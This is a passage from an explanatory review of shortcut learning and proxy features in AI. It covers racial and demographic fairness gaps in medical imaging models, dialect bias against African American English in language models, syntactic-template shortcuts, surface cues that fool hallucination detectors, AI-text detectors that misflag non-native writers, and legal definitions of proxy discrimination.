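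Models that encoded an attribute more strongly had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. *Shortcut testing*, a method from *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tests for this correlation.

A comparison between models can't show what any one of them uses, because a training setting might increase both the encoding and the gap without one causing the other. Yang and colleagues came closer to an experiment when they tried to correct the models. One method, DANN, trains a second network to guess the patient's group from the features and adjusts the encoder until the guesses fail. In detecting enlarged hearts, ordinary models had a gap of about 20 points between the oldest and youngest adults. DANN could close it with little loss of AUC,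 but so could GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the group with the worst results and doesn't remove any information. Closing a gap therefore doesn't prove that the encoded attribute caused it.

The corrections often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the models on five outside datasets and compared their fairness gaps there with the gaps on their original data. For age and effusion, the correlation between the two gaps was 0.98. For pneumothorax and groups defined by sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer on their original data tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of 16 combinations of attribute and label and weakly positive in three more. A model trained on CheXpert missed disease about equally often in men and women in that dataset. When it was tested on data from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-CXR,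 its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men.

Across 42 tests at outside hospitals, choosing the model that encoded the least about an attribute gave smaller fairness gaps on average than choosing the model that had been fairest in its original setting. This would be expected if the models relied on demographic cues whose link to disease changes between hospitals. It would also be expected if models that strongly encode an attribute were more sensitive to how images look in general, including the marks of a particular machine. Either explanation supports the advice of Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, who recommends in Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that hospitals test any outside model on their own patients.

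### Comparing similar patients

Racial groups in these collections also differ in age and rates of disease. In MIMIC-CXR, Black patients are on average five years younger than White patients, and 38% of their images have no finding, compared with 29% for White patients. To see how much of the gap such differences explain, Glocker and colleagues kept the trained models unchanged and drew new test sets from the same images so that the groups matched in size, age and rates of disease.

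| Measure | Test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients called healthy, CheXpert | Original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| | Matched | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Sick patients called healthy, MIMIC-CXR | Original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| | Matched | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Effusions detected, CheXpert | Original | 77% | 78% | 71% |
| | Matched | 78% | 80% | 72% |
| Effusions detected, MIMIC-CXR | Original | 84% | 84% | 79% |
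| | Matched | 85% | 82% | 80% |

Matching patients for age and disease removed most or all of the difference in underdiagnosis. If the model had raised the "no finding" score of every Black patient, the difference would have remained after matching. The result is evidence against the model relying directly on race for this label. The harm remains, since the model classified 25% of sick Black patients in the original data as healthy. Matching also can't correct for biased labels.

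The difference for effusion barely changed. The groups still differed in ways that Glocker and colleagues had not matched, including sex (women account for 60% of the Black patients' images in MIMIC-CXR and 43% of the White patients') and perhaps severity of illness. But of the results in their study, this one does the least to rule out reliance on race.

They also tested each model on the other hospital's images. The gaps hardly changed, which they take as a sign that the gaps come from the patients in the test set rather than from a bias learned in training. But effusion was less common among Black patients in both collections, so both models could have learned the same shortcut.

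In a further test, Glocker and colleagues trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together. Training on race and sex did not improve its diagnoses, and disease, sex and race mostly varied along different directions in its features. Black patients' scores for effusion still differed from other patients' scores in statistical tests. The researchers report no strong evidence of reliance on race but can't exclude a weak effect.

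### One threshold for two groups

A model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still make different errors in each. In this drawing, H is a healthy patient, S is a sick one, and group B's scores are group A's plus 0.2.

| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | H | H | H | S | H | S | S | S | | |
| Group B | | | H | H | H | S | H | S | S | S |

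In both groups, the sick patient scores higher than the healthy one in 15 of 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.94. If the model classifies everyone scoring above 0.45 as sick, it detects three of the four sick patients in group A and wrongly flags one of the four healthy ones. In group B, it detects all four sick patients and wrongly flags two healthy ones. Raising group B's threshold to 0.65 would give it the same error rates as group A.

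Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether real models behave like this. They took nine publicly available encoders, left them unchanged, and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's features for each of 13 findings, which gave 117 models. Each model had one threshold, set to detect 80% of cases in a separate set of patients. The table compares the racial groups with the highest and lowest values at each hospital.

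| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median difference in AUC (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Models with a significant difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false positives per 100 healthy images (expected by chance) | 12 (4) | 6 (3) |

"Healthy" here means without the finding in question. The difference in false positives remained significant in 88 models when the researchers averaged over the two hospitals and matched patients by view and age band.

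Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed disease, as in the drawing. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median model raised false alarms for 13% of Hispanic patients' images and 28% of White patients' images. Its detection rates were 50% for Hispanic patients and 70% for White patients. Across all ages, though, the differences in detection rates within each hospital were not significant.

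The lack of significant differences in AUC doesn't rule out a moderate difference in ranking between groups. Lotfinia and colleagues checked the power of their test by adding noise to one group's scores. When the noise created a typical AUC difference of 0.042, the test detected it only a quarter of the time, and it detected a difference of 0.078 only about two thirds of the time. For age, the AUC did differ significantly in 64 of the 117 models.

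Equal ranking also doesn't rule out a proxy feature. A model that added 0.2 to every score in group B because of a racial cue would produce the pattern in the drawing. A model that ignored race would also produce it if healthy patients in group B had more old scars on their lungs or if staff X-rayed them differently. The pattern is evidence against a model that is simply worse at recognising disease in one group.

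The researchers then repeated the study with 299 more models, training encoders in three ways, balancing the racial groups in some of the training data, and sometimes deleting words about race, sex and age from the accompanying reports. None of this removed the difference in false positives. A randomly initialised encoder, which had learned nothing, gave a median difference of 9.3 per 100, almost the same as the public encoders' 9.2. An encoder therefore doesn't have to learn about race for the difference to appear. But Glocker and colleagues' probes could recover race from random features, and here too the final classifier was trained on real diagnoses, so it could still have used a racial cue that the random encoder preserved.

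Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see three problems with separate thresholds: the hospital has to know each patient's group, the boundaries of self-reported race are unclear, and each added attribute multiplies the number of thresholds, leaving data from few patients for setting each one. Lotter's thresholds by X-ray view avoid the first two problems, and they reduced the racial difference in detected disease from 7.7 to 4.2 points in one model. Among Yang and colleagues' models for "no finding", those with smaller differences in error rates between groups tended to have larger differences in how well their predicted probabilities matched the actual rates.

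### Race outside the heart

In heart scans, most of the information about race lies outside the heart. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, studied models that outline the heart's chambers and muscle in MRI scans so that doctors can measure how well the heart pumps. Earlier studies had found that the accuracy of these outlines differed by race when the training data were unbalanced. The researchers used scans of 218 Black and 218 White volunteers, matched for age and sex, all from one site in England. They first trained networks to recognise race, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

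| What the network received | Accuracy for race |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.9% |
| Image with the heart blurred | 91.3% |
| Experts' outlines of the heart only | 74.2% |
| Image cropped to the heart | 55.4% |

Heatmaps supported the same conclusion. The strongest response was in the heart in only 6% of test images, in other parts of the body (such as fat under the skin) in 42%, and in imaging artefacts (such as faint echoes of the skin) in 50%.

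The models that drew the outlines also encoded race. A simple classifier could identify race from their features with about 95% accuracy, even when a model's training set contained only Black or only White volunteers. Such a model can't have learned race as a shortcut, because race never varied in its training data.

Training on cropped images narrowed the gap in outline accuracy between Black and White volunteers but didn't close it, so the surroundings of the heart probably contribute to the gap. This doesn't prove that the model relies on race, because cropping removes everything around the heart, not only cues to race. In another test, the researchers matched the volunteers by body-mass index as well as age. The accuracy of predicting race fell to 55.4% again, but the gap in outline accuracy remained. This suggests that a model can perform unequally for two groups even when it has little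 information about which group a person belongs to. However, the test set had only 84 people.

Cropping has had similarly mixed results for chest X-rays. Sutariya and Petersen cropped images to a box around the lungs and tested their model at an outside hospital. The probe's AUC for race fell from 0.623 to 0.593, and the average racial difference in diagnostic AUC fell from 0.078 to 0.068, while diagnostic performance barely declined. Blanking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered the probe's AUC further, to 0.566, but the racial difference was 0.079, about the same as without cropping, and diagnostic performance worsened.

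### Removing race from the features

A more direct way to measure reliance is to remove an attribute and see what happens to the diagnosis, as Sharma did with age and sex. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this for 24 attributes, ten findings and six encoders, using 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR. For each attribute, they subtracted the part of the features that a linear formula could predict from it, then trained a new disease classifier on what was left.

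| Attribute | AUC of the probe | Average fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

How well a probe could recover an attribute was a poor predictor of how much removing it mattered. The strength of the attribute's association with the finding was a much better predictor and explained about half of the variation. Removing race also barely changed the racial difference in diagnostic AUC, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues also tested CheXzero, a large model that learns from X-rays and their reports. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* had found that such a model had larger fairness gaps than radiologists and encoded demographics more strongly, but removing race from CheXzero's features lowered its AUC by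 only 0.0013.

AUC is a poor measure of whether a model relies on race, so these results are weaker evidence against reliance than they appear, as an illustrative calculation for effusion shows. In Glocker and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR data, 27% of White patients' images and 16% of Black patients' images show an effusion. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.90 within each group, there are four White patients for every Black patient, and a single threshold for both groups gives an overall false positive rate of 20%. The first row below describes a model that ignores race, and the second describes one that uses race as fully as the two rates of disease justify. Both rows assume normally distributed scores with equal spread.

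| Model | AUC, all patients | False positives, White | False positives, Black | Detected, White | Detected, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores race | 0.900 | 20% | 20% | 83% | 83% |
| Uses race | 0.902 | 22% | 13% | 85% | 75% |
| Glocker and colleagues' real model | 0.90 | 22% | 15% | 84% | 79% |

Using race raises the AUC by only 0.002 but creates a nine-point difference in false positives. A model whose AUC falls by only 0.0015 after race is removed could therefore still rely on race enough to affect many patients. The AUC within each group wouldn't show this reliance either, because adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves it unchanged. The real model's error rates lie between those of the two imaginary models, which suggests that it may rely on race, but milder effusions among Black patients could produce the same rates.

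An experiment like the one Zech and colleagues ran with hospitals could separate the two explanations. Researchers would build three training sets in which the races match in age, sex, view and severity of disease. Effusion would be more common among White patients in the first set, equally common in the second, and more common among Black patients in the third. Researchers would train a model on each set and test all three on the same patients, choosing thresholds that give the same overall false positive rate. If the models rely on race, the difference in false positive rates between Black and White patients should shrink in the second model and reverse in the third. If the difference comes from the patients' bodies or from how staff took the images, it should stay about the same in all three. Lotfinia and colleagues' balanced training data don't provide this test, because they equalised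 the number of images from each race rather than the rates of disease, and only for the encoder.

A quicker test would keep a trained model and its threshold, remove race from the features, and count each group's false positives again. Removing an unrelated direction of similar size would serve as a control. It is hard to remove race completely without removing anything else. After Kim and colleagues' linear removal, a small neural network could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91. The removal may also erase some signs of disease, as in Sharma's audit.

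## Wording, dialect and sentence patterns in language models

In text, the low-level features are words, spelling, grammar and style. A misleading cue can be a single word, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, or a dialect or sentence pattern that runs through the whole text. Software can search a classifier for single-word cues.

Reliance on proxy features is easier to test in text than in X-rays. A person can rewrite a sentence in another dialect and keep its meaning roughly the same, whereas nobody can change a patient's race in an X-ray without altering the rest of the image. If the model's output changes after the rewrite, the model relies on something in the wording.

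### The same statement in two dialects

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models respond to African American English (AAE). Its method, *matched guise probing*, adapts a sociolinguistics experiment in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in AAE and their translations into standard American English. For example, one tweet begins "I be so happy", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into prompts that did not mention race, such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be", and recorded the probability of each possible next word.

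The score for an adjective x is the average, over all pairs of tweets, of

log [P(x | AAE version) / P(x | standard version)].

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the AAE version and 1% after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the adjective's score. A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more strongly with AAE. The researchers also used 2,000 unmatched tweets in each dialect, because topics vary with dialect in real life. The two sets gave consistent results, so the main figures combine them.

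Hofmann and colleagues tested which adjectives 12 versions of five language models (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) associated with African American English (AAE). The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies between 1933 and 1969 that asked Americans which traits they associated with different ethnic groups. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly associated with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five that participants chose for Black Americans in 1933 and 1951. On average, the models' top adjectives for AAE were less favourable than those chosen for Black Americans in any of the three human studies.

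The researchers then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The jobs least associated with AAE included psychologist, professor and economist, while those most associated with it included cook, soldier and guard. Singer, musician and comedian also had strong associations with AAE. Jobs more strongly associated with AAE tended to have lower prestige, but there were many exceptions, and the association accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige.

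In two mock trials, the tweet was the defendant's statement and the only evidence.

| Outcome | AAE | Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentenced to death, rather than life, for first-degree murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The researchers adjusted each outcome's probability for the probability the model gave that word without a tweet, so the rates mean little in themselves and the differences between them matter more. These differences appeared in every model that could do the task, though one version of T5 reversed the result for death sentences. Courts don't decide cases from a tweet alone, and the experiment doesn't show how much dialect would affect a decision based on real evidence as well.

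Hofmann and colleagues found that the results weren't explained by a bad response to dialects in general or to errors. They tested this with texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts containing random errors. They also tested eight features of AAE separately, including "finna" for the near future and "ain't" as a general negative. Each feature made the stereotyped adjectives more likely, and texts with more of these features had a stronger effect. The outputs can't show whether a model first infers that the writer is Black or links the dialect to the adjectives directly, but the dialect works as a proxy feature either way.

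### Asking about race openly

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", when the prompts explicitly named Black people, although their top adjectives for AAE were all negative. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether training with human feedback, in which people's ratings of outputs guide further training, reduces the prejudice against AAE. They compared GPT-3, which lacked this training, with GPT-3.5, which had it. The table gives the average favourability of the top five adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2.

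| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names Black people | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Contains text in AAE | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The gap between the two rows grew from 1.37 to 2.08, but only the change in the first row is statistically significant. Successive models usually differ in more than one respect, so human feedback may not be the only cause of these changes. Larger models predicted AAE text better and produced fewer stereotypes when a prompt named a race, but their stereotypes about AAE were stronger.

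Hofmann and colleagues trace the association to web text, which includes mock African American English that people write to ridicule its speakers. A language model learns to predict such text, but what people tend to write about a speaker is a poor proxy for what the speaker is like, so the model can predict the text well and still misjudge the speaker. Developers filter out open racism and train models against it, but the common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat African American English and Standard American English alike.

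### What changed in newer models

The models in the 2024 results are now several generations old. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages, each written in both dialects. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE minus the share for standard English.

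| Question | Average gap | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −0.774 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −0.688 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker hireable? | −0.305 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −0.179 | 16 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +0.153 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +0.091 | 18 of 19 |

The first gap is the hardest to interpret, because many workplaces treat standard English as part of a professional tone, and a model's answers may reflect that convention. The questions about hiring and intelligence concern the person rather than the tone. Törnberg also added features of AAE systematically, so the texts may contain more of them than ordinary writing does, which would enlarge the gaps.

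In a separate experiment, Törnberg kept the dialect the same and changed only the first name in short biographies. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically White names (+0.031), although 18 rated them as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained against discrimination by name, which auditors can easily spot, and have overcorrected in hiring while leaving the dialect penalty in place. The experiment can't confirm this, since it examined only the finished models. An audit that changed only names would have missed the dialect penalty, which is the larger problem.

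Dialect bias also depends on whether a model rates texts separately or together. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-class model rate the tweets in Hofmann and colleagues' pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They measured the gap between the two versions' ratings as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, where 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. When the models rated tweets one at a time, most gaps were small to moderate. The gap for "articulation" was 0.59 to 0.69 in all three models, and the gap for "determination" was below 0.2. When the models rated both versions together, the gaps mostly grew, by 52% on average in DeepSeek-V3. A recruiter who asks a model to rank applicants is doing something closer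 to this joint rating.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that labelling the dialect in the prompt often widened the gap. They present this as contrary to the 2024 study, but that study's open prompts named a race rather than a dialect. *Aligning to What?* (2025) challenges the 2024 study more directly. It used matched guise probing on models trained with human feedback and found unfavourable adjectives for African Americans even when the prompt named them. The contrast between polite answers about race and harsh judgments of dialect therefore doesn't hold for every model.

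The penalty for dialect also varies between models. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) asked three models whether the writer of a sentence was a software engineer or a janitor. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor for 14 of 15 AAE sentences and 8 of 15 standard ones. Llama 3.2 chose it for 3 AAE sentences and 1 standard one, and Phi-4 Mini for 2 of each. Claude Haiku also suggested names such as Jamal and Tyrone only for the AAE writers, which is some evidence that it links the dialect to race. When the models were asked whether the writer was likely to get into trouble, their answers hardly differed between dialects. None of these newer studies repeated the mock trials. Ullasci and colleagues' sample is also small, and some pairs differ in more than grammar. In one, "fighting" becomes "throw hands",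 and in another even the standard version contains "ain't".

Reasoning before answering has mixed effects on bias. Ullasci and colleagues told models to think step by step about whether dialect was influencing their judgment. Another language model scored the bias in the answers from 1 to 10, and the gap between dialects fell from 2.03 to 0.68 for Claude Haiku but rose from 1.19 to 1.95 for Llama. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on tests of stereotypes in general, reasoning greatly reduced bias scores in GPT and Claude models but made no significant difference in Gemini and Llama models. The newest models in the dialect studies date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

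### A cue that people also respond to

Unlike an X-ray machine's exposure setting, dialect has a social meaning, and people judge one another by it. Hofmann and colleagues cite research in which callers who sounded Black had less success arranging to view homes in mostly white areas. In another experiment, listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi as more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when he used African American English. Speaking a dialect can also be part of belonging to a community, so dialect may partly define the social category as well as correlate with it.

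This makes the problem harder to detect than reliance on a hospital's stamp, which a test at another hospital can expose. The prejudice against AAE is widespread in American life and in text from the web, and Törnberg found its effects in models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. A model that reproduces it may therefore agree with human judgments across many datasets. Among the objections to spurious correlations that Bell and Wang collected, harm applies here even if failure on new data does not.

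Dialect is also harder to remove than a metal token in an X-ray, which can be cropped out without losing any information about the patient. Translating AAE into standard English can lose meaning. "I be so happy" describes something that happens habitually, a distinction that "I am so happy" doesn't mark. The matched tweets therefore separate dialect from content only approximately. Kondapally and colleagues instead left the text unchanged and trained Llama to give both versions the same score. This narrowed the gap for some traits but widened it for others, and worked less reliably when the model compared the versions side by side.

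### Sentence patterns and subjects

Other cues in text have little social meaning. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied *syntactic templates*, which are frequent sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the sequence adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most questions with this pattern in the training data are about geography, a model can learn to treat the pattern as a sign that a question is about geography. A template τ is a misleading cue for a subject area d when P(τ | d) is much larger than P(τ). In the paper's opening example, a model answers "France" both to this question and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but is nonsense.

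The researchers controlled the correlation by building a training set of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what genre a work belongs to. Each kind of fact had its own template. The wording was deliberately vague, as in "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so that it gave no hint of the subject. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on these examples. They then tested each fact with its own template and with the template of another subject, using five kinds of wording. The table gives the accuracy of the smallest and largest models.

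| Wording | 1 billion parameters: own template | 1 billion: another subject's | 13 billion: own template | 13 billion: another subject's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 42% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 40% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 41% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words in the same pattern | 24% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different pattern | 53% | 44% | 84% | 50% |

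With the training wording, accuracy fell by 51 points in the smaller model and 54 in the larger one when the template no longer matched the subject. If the models had only memorised which answer goes with which name, changing the template would have made little difference. The antonym row shows that the models gave the trained answer almost as often when an antonym changed the meaning of the sentence.

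Two details limit the conclusion. Accuracy collapsed with random words even though the parts of speech stayed in the same order, so the models can't have relied on the grammatical pattern alone. They probably also used some of the template's familiar words. The vague wording also didn't specify which fact the researchers wanted, so the template was one of the few clues to it, and some loss of accuracy was inevitable.

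Shaib and colleagues tested existing models to find out whether ordinary training produces the same reliance. They used two tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions that reuses fixed templates. In Sentiment140, the model judges whether a tweet is positive or negative, and in E-SNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows accuracy when the researchers replaced words in the templates with synonyms.

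| Model | Sentiment140: matching template | Sentiment140: other template | E-SNLI: matching template | E-SNLI: other template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% | 48% | 61% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% | 44% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% | 33% | 84% | 81% |

These results are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. The researchers didn't know which templates each model had seen with which examples, so they counted a template as matching whenever its original wording produced the right answer. A model that merely found some templates confusing would also do worse on those not counted as matching. Many of the Sentiment140 figures for GPT-4o-mini and Llama are simple fractions, such as eighths and ninths, which suggests they come from few prompts. Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these tasks, and Shaib and colleagues call their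 results for GPT-4o and Llama speculative. They did not test reasoning models.

### Why a wrong guess can look confident

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement from a language model. Many methods for detecting hallucinations look for signs of uncertainty. They may check how much probability the model gave its own words, ask the same question several times and compare the answers, or train a probe on the model's internal state. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these methods still work when a surface cue suggests the answer.

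The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a name, a birth city, an employer and other attributes, and trained small language models on descriptions of half of them. With probability ρ, which the researchers varied, a person's surname determined the attribute. Otherwise, the attribute was chosen at random. They then asked the models about people who were not in the training data, so any specific answer had to be a guess. At ρ = 0, some of the detectors worked well. As ρ rose, their AUCs fell, and at 0.9 most of them were of little use. The same happened when the researchers added the invented people to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

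A small calculation shows why. Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities and the model has learned the training data as well as possible.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the likeliest city for an unknown person | 1% | 90.1% |
| Ten repeated answers about that person | usually ten different cities | about nine the same |
| Probability given to the right city for a memorised person | near 100% | near 100% |

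Guesses are easy to distinguish from memories unless surnames and cities are correlated, in which case the two look much alike. The 90.1% is the true share of people with that surname who come from that city, but the model gives the same figure for the one in ten who come from somewhere else. Its confidence therefore can't separate right guesses from wrong ones among people with that surname. In a population where surnames and cities are unrelated, the model would be just as confident and almost always wrong. A probe may fail for a related reason if guessing from a strong association leaves much the same internal state as recalling a fact.

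Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for kernel regression, a simpler method that approximates very wide neural networks. In part of their artificial data, a surface cue gives the right label, +1 or −1, 99% of the time, so the best average prediction has magnitude 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. In the rest of the data the labels are random, so the best prediction is 0. With enough training data, the model's output on unseen inputs approaches these values, even if the model has memorised every training example. A detector that flags outputs below a fixed confidence, such as 0.9, will miss every wrong guess that follows the cue.

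Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unknown people worked less well as ρ rose, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million. Accuracy on people the models did know fell too.

Wang and colleagues could not control ρ in a real model's training data, so they estimated it from Wikipedia. For each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they divided the number of articles that mention both the question's subject and the model's answer by the number that mention either. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models were more confident, and repeated the same answer more often, when this overlap was high. Subjects and correct answers also tend to appear together, so this result alone does not show a fault. Stronger evidence comes from the two smaller models, where detectors became worse at separating true answers from false ones as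 the overlap rose. In the group with the highest overlap, most detectors did barely better than chance.

### Plain wording and machine authorship

Detectors of machine-written text can mistake a person's style for a sign of a machine. Many of them use *perplexity*, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. It is

exp(−average of ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, because language models favour likely words. People who write in a second language may also use common words and simple sentences:

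machine authorship → predictable wording ← smaller vocabulary

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The average false positive rate was 61.2% for the TOEFL essays and 5.2% for the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays. All seven flagged 18 of them, and these had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

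The researchers then had ChatGPT change the essays' wording. When it gave the TOEFL essays a richer vocabulary, the detectors' false positive rate fell to 11.8%. When it simplified the American essays, the rate rose to 56.7%. The first result is better evidence that the detectors relied on vocabulary, because the essays became less likely to be flagged after ChatGPT edited them. In the second, ChatGPT had rewritten part of the text, so the detectors were not simply wrong to flag it.

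The two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language. TOEFL candidates write to a set format in an exam, and *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) suggests that such conditions may explain part of the gaps between groups. Liang and colleagues also compared the abstracts of 1,574 machine-learning papers written before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts from countries where English is not the main language had lower perplexity, but the difference was only modestly significant (p = 0.035).

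Predictability remains central to many detectors. Of the 13 public detectors that *Style as a Confound* (2026) selected for a test on non-native academic writing, ten compute their scores from a language model's word probabilities and three are trained classifiers. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) examines whether trained detectors, too, mostly measure how typical the wording is.

The best commercial detectors now make far fewer false accusations overall. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT and found that both very rarely labeled them "AI". GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted low-confidence verdicts. Even when the overall rate is low, it can be higher for a minority of writers. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a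 2026 test in which 16 detectors flagged essays by learners of English more often, and a 2025 audit in which open detectors mistook up to 78% of human text for machine text. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under its 300-word minimum. The paper raises the same concern about false positives for autistic writers.

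Many people now write with some help from AI, which makes the label "AI-written" less clear. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64–80% of published abstracts after light editing by AI, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. A student who writes an essay in another language and uses AI to translate it may be flagged for the same reason. The flag is correct in that some of the words came from AI, but a teacher usually wants to know whether the student did the work.

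The link between non-native writing and predictable wording may not hold in every language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) repeated the investigation in Czech and found that non-native speakers' essays were on average *less* predictable than native speakers'. Its conclusions about bias in detectors also differ considerably from those of Liang and colleagues. A detector that treats predictable wording as a sign of machine writing would tend to wrongly flag native speakers of Czech more often than non-native speakers.

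## What makes a feature a proxy for a social category

A detector that flags plain English as machine-written wrongly flags the work of many people who learned English as a second language. Whether plain wording is a *proxy* for where those people come from is a separate question, and the answer can have legal consequences. US law requires a strong justification for decisions based on race or sex (*disparate treatment*), and a much weaker one for decisions based on something else that turn out worse for one race or sex (*disparate impact*). If a feature counts as a proxy for race, a decision based on it may need the stronger justification.

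Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, a legal scholar's draft paper, sets out the question with three letters:

- P is the feature that may be a proxy, such as a postal code.
- S is the social category, such as race.
- T is the target, such as whether someone will repay a loan.

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson uses the term *hard proxy problem* for the question of when a feature P is a proxy for a social category S in a decision that uses P to find people with a trait T. She distinguishes this from the practical problem of keeping proxies out of a model. Nobody can tell whether a practical fix has worked without knowing which features are proxies.

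### Why correlation is not enough

A feature P can correlate with a social category S without being a proxy for it. If any correlation were enough, nearly everything would be a proxy. In records on a million people, a correlation of 0.002 is distinguishable from zero, and few facts about people correlate more weakly than that with race or sex. Even a strongly correlated feature may not be a proxy. Height correlates strongly with sex, but an employer who needs tall workers and measures every applicant's height is selecting for height itself.

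Setting a minimum strength would not solve this, because the strength of a correlation also depends on how common the feature is. Hellman discusses a hiring model that marks down graduates of Wellesley and Smith, two women's colleges. Suppose half of all applicants are women, one woman in 1,000 went to Wellesley, and no man did. Every applicant with a Wellesley degree is then a woman, but the correlation between having the degree and sex across all applicants is only about 0.02. A threshold low enough to include the degree would also include many features that nobody would call proxies.

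Courts and programmers have not agreed on a better rule. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, reports that US courts have called location and ancestry proxies for race but have declined to do so for certain hairstyles that people strongly associate with race. It adds that online purchases or membership of an online group may correlate with race more closely than postal code, the proxy people think of first.

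### Predicting through the category

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) define proxy discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful at least in part because it does so. The decision-maker does not have to know this. A statistician can test for it by controlling for the social category S, which means comparing people with the same S, and checking whether the feature P still predicts the target T.

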